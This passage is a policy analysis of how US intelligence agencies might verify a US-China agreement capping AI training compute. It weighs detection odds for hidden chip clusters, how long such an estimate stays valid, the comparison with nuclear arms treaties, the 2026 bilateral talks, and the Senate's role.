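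Judging motives separately from the ability to detect cheating shows how much the conclusion depends on motives. If the agencies find nothing by the end of a year's run, the formula for a clean record lowers the 25% chance of a secret project only to about 17%. A reader who began at 60% should still be at 47%. Most of the reassurance comes from the starting figure, in which the agencies have low confidence. The judgments on START and New START also relied heavily on Russia's reasons not to cheat, but there was no published number that a sceptical senator could replace with a different starting point.

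The estimate expires because the project will need fewer than 45,000 chips as training becomes more efficient. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for gains in training efficiency was 5.3 times a year. At that rate, the project would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about 11 months, and the cluster rule would no longer cover it. The expiry date leaves about a month's margin. At a threefold annual gain, the rule would cover the project for about 16 months. These calculations assume that the ban on efficiency research does not slow progress, which seems fair when the agencies cannot check it.

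### Which lines each side would quote

Supporters of the agreement would quote the 90%. They could accurately say that the agencies would be very likely to detect a banned run at a declared data centre, but a cheater would avoid declared data centres. Supporters would also say that the agencies think China is unlikely to cheat.

Opponents would quote "almost no chance" from the research row because it is the most alarming phrase in the document. But it overstates what a cheater would gain from breaking the research rule alone, since a better training method produces a banned model only if someone then runs it on enough chips. Opponents would do better to cite the 40%. Some would prefer the dissenting 15%, and would probably leave out its assumption about smuggled chips. Opponents could also describe the 25% figure on motives as one chance in four, while supporters could call it "unlikely".

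Senators who wanted a delay would argue that better evidence was promised within six months. In October 1999 the agencies were already revising their test ban estimate, which was a good reason to wait. But six months is more than half the time the AI estimate would stay valid. The delay might also produce no inspections unless both countries agreed to open their chip stocks to inspectors before the agreement took effect.

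Figures would make it easier for journalists and other senators to check a quotation against the page, though people could still quote selectively. The public could not check quotations from the letters on New START.

### Where the comparison with nuclear treaties weakens

The Joint Staff could weigh an extra Russian warhead against American submarines that would survive any attack, but there is no comparable calculation for AI. Proposed compute limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the specimen estimate changes completely depending on the limit. A year-long run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 91,000 chips, while one of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 90, which fit in a few server racks. At the lower limit, every figure in the table for hidden chips and clusters would be close to zero.

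Officials who disagree about what AI will do will also disagree about which violations matter. Donald Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). "SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. If Trump is right, even a small secret lead could be significant, and few agreements would pass a test of military significance. Someone who expects AI to spread like other industrial technologies could tolerate much larger violations.

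Another difference is that governments owned the missiles START limited, while companies own most of the chips and data centres, and one site may serve customers in many countries. Inspectors would need to see equipment whose owners have commercial secrets to protect. The US government balked at intrusive inspection of its own missile plants in the 1980s, and American AI companies would have similar objections to Chinese inspectors.

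Washington would also need to make its own companies comply. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that the accord asks for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee, but creates no enforceable federal requirements. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former negotiator of binding security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt these controls, wording that nobody could test. An inspector would be equally unable to test compliance with a treaty written in those terms.

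AI's civilian character also helps monitors, because companies that buy, install and rent out chips leave far more records that outsiders can read, such as contracts and customs declarations, than a Soviet missile factory did.

The speed of change matters most for how officials would use an estimate. The agencies' 1997 estimate on the test ban looked ten years ahead, and the physics of seismic waves did not change in that time. The Senate voted on New START almost six months after its Intelligence Committee received the estimate for that treaty. If the Senate took as long over the AI agreement, the specimen estimate would be valid for about four more months after the vote. A treaty with a ten-year term would outlast a dozen such estimates, so senators would be voting mainly on whether monitoring would keep up with the changes. They could attach a condition that required a new estimate every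 year, with the violation size reset each time.

Finally, the agencies had seven years of SALT I compliance to examine before they graded SALT II, but they have no record of violations, false alarms or disputes for training limits. The figures in any real estimate would therefore depend more on analysts' assumptions than the treaty grades did, which is why two of the specimen's four rows are marked low confidence.

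### Whether partial verification is enough

Partial verification would cover the large data centres and most chips, and rely on intelligence to find the rest. The AI Futures Project is the clearest public defender of this approach. Its lowest estimate of what China could hide is more than four times the 45,000 chips in the specimen, so the group would expect the agreement to fail the specimen's standard. But it would reject that standard, because the group compares a hidden project with the declared ones, and 45,000 chips is only about 0.02% of the world total it assumes.

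MIRI says that a deal covering only large projects is not enough, because under the halt it wants, declared projects would not pull ahead of a hidden one. But it argues that large projects would be hard to hide, so it is more optimistic about monitoring than this standard might suggest.

Other researchers doubt that today's methods are ready. Baker, Brundage and colleagues say verification depends on significant research progress. The hidden project in the specimen is also within the range of sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out.

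The AI Futures Project and MIRI disagree more about what a hidden project could do than about what satellites and inspectors can find. Better monitoring would therefore not settle their argument, just as it would not have settled the 1980s argument about "effective" verification. Partial verification looks adequate for an agreement that slows both countries while declared projects keep a large lead. It looks much weaker for a pause, because a cheater gains more the longer the pause lasts, and the agencies would have to detect small projects instead of only limiting the size of large ones.

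American politicians have asked for both kinds of deal. In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI systems and to consider a mutual pause in developing them, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Agencies would need to know which models exist to monitor the testing rules, but to monitor a pause they would need to know that nobody was training a new one. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a comprehensive AI treaty the same month and compared it to Reagan and Gorbachev's nuclear agreement. The comparison suits a ban better than a cap, because any INF missile found after the deadline was a violation, whereas a data centre training a model under a cap may be doing so legally.

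The administration has resisted strict limits on competitive grounds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead". Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules that would not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Neither argument is about cheating, so evidence that the agencies could catch a secret run would probably not change either man's mind.

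### What the intelligence agencies have said and must report

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI about a page in its public threat assessment in March. It called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and said China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It described advanced chips as the basis of the most advanced AI research. But it did not estimate how many chips China has or say whether the agencies would notice a secret training run.

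It came closest in the part on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which said that dual-use technologies in new weapons systems make the development of those systems harder for the agencies to detect. AI chips are also dual-use, but the passage was about weapons. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), this edition treated AI far more prominently than the 2024 and 2025 editions. It mostly discussed AI as an influence on other threats, such as through its use in choosing military targets.

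Congress required the assessment, and it could require an estimate on AI in the same way. The intelligence authorisation act for 2026 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025) ordered a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese advances in biotechnology and amended a requirement to monitor Iran's enrichment of uranium. Its section on the development and use of AI deals with the agencies' own systems, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025).

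The bills for 2027 have the same emphasis. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes 11 sections on AI, on matters such as sharing threat information with developers and labelling AI output used in targeting. None calls for an assessment of how well the agencies could detect foreign training runs, although the bill's classified annex may go further. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) listed more money for frontier models, a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and more sharing of information about AI threats.

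Two provisions in the Senate bill would still help anyone writing a monitoring estimate. One would make Directive 203's analytic standards law, including the rule that separates likelihood from confidence. The other would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the commerce secretary granted it. Over time, those analyses could improve the agencies' knowledge of where legally exported chips go, but not where smuggled ones do.

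### The talks with China since September 2026

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026 for the first time since 2024. At a White House summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and on what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

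Bessent described its purpose on 10 November, in remarks covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The reported remarks did not mention a limit on training. Exchanging methods gives the agencies little to verify, because a government that withholds a method breaks no limit.

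Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (TechRadar, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

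Bessent's account of what Xi agreed to is one side's description, like the American statement on heavy missiles in the SS-19 dispute, and analysts would have no common text to judge Chinese behaviour against. The promise is also among the hardest kinds to monitor. Satellite images can show that a strike took place, but only people inside the command, or its records, could show whether an officer made the decision or approved a machine's choice without reviewing it.

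Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. After Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but at the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Whether the Senate would vote

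An agreement with China does not have to be a treaty. Presidents also make executive agreements, some on their own authority and others with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Congress approved the SALT I limits on missile launchers this way in 1972. A president can also make a political commitment that has no legal force, and the September and November understandings on AI appear to be commitments of this kind.

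Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which Jesse Helms invoked in 1988, only a treaty or an act of Congress can oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could argue over whether a cap on AI training limits armaments, because both the armed forces and millions of civilians use large AI models.

Congress would probably have a say anyway, because a president would probably need a new law to stop private companies from training large models. Such a law would need a majority in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A treaty would need 67 votes if all senators were present, and the 17 senators who wrote to Trump in September are about a quarter of that. Republican presidents have had much more success with arms treaties than Democratic presidents, so Trump might gain support that a Democrat could not,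 although the sample is very small.

If the president made an AI agreement as a political commitment instead of a treaty, Congress would not have to hold hearings like those that produced the estimates on START and New START. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, so Congress passed a law that gave it time to review the deal and required the secretary of state to report on how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance. Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 without a vote in Congress. A similar review law for AI agreements could require an estimate from the intelligence agencies, with a public version that listed the weak provisions.
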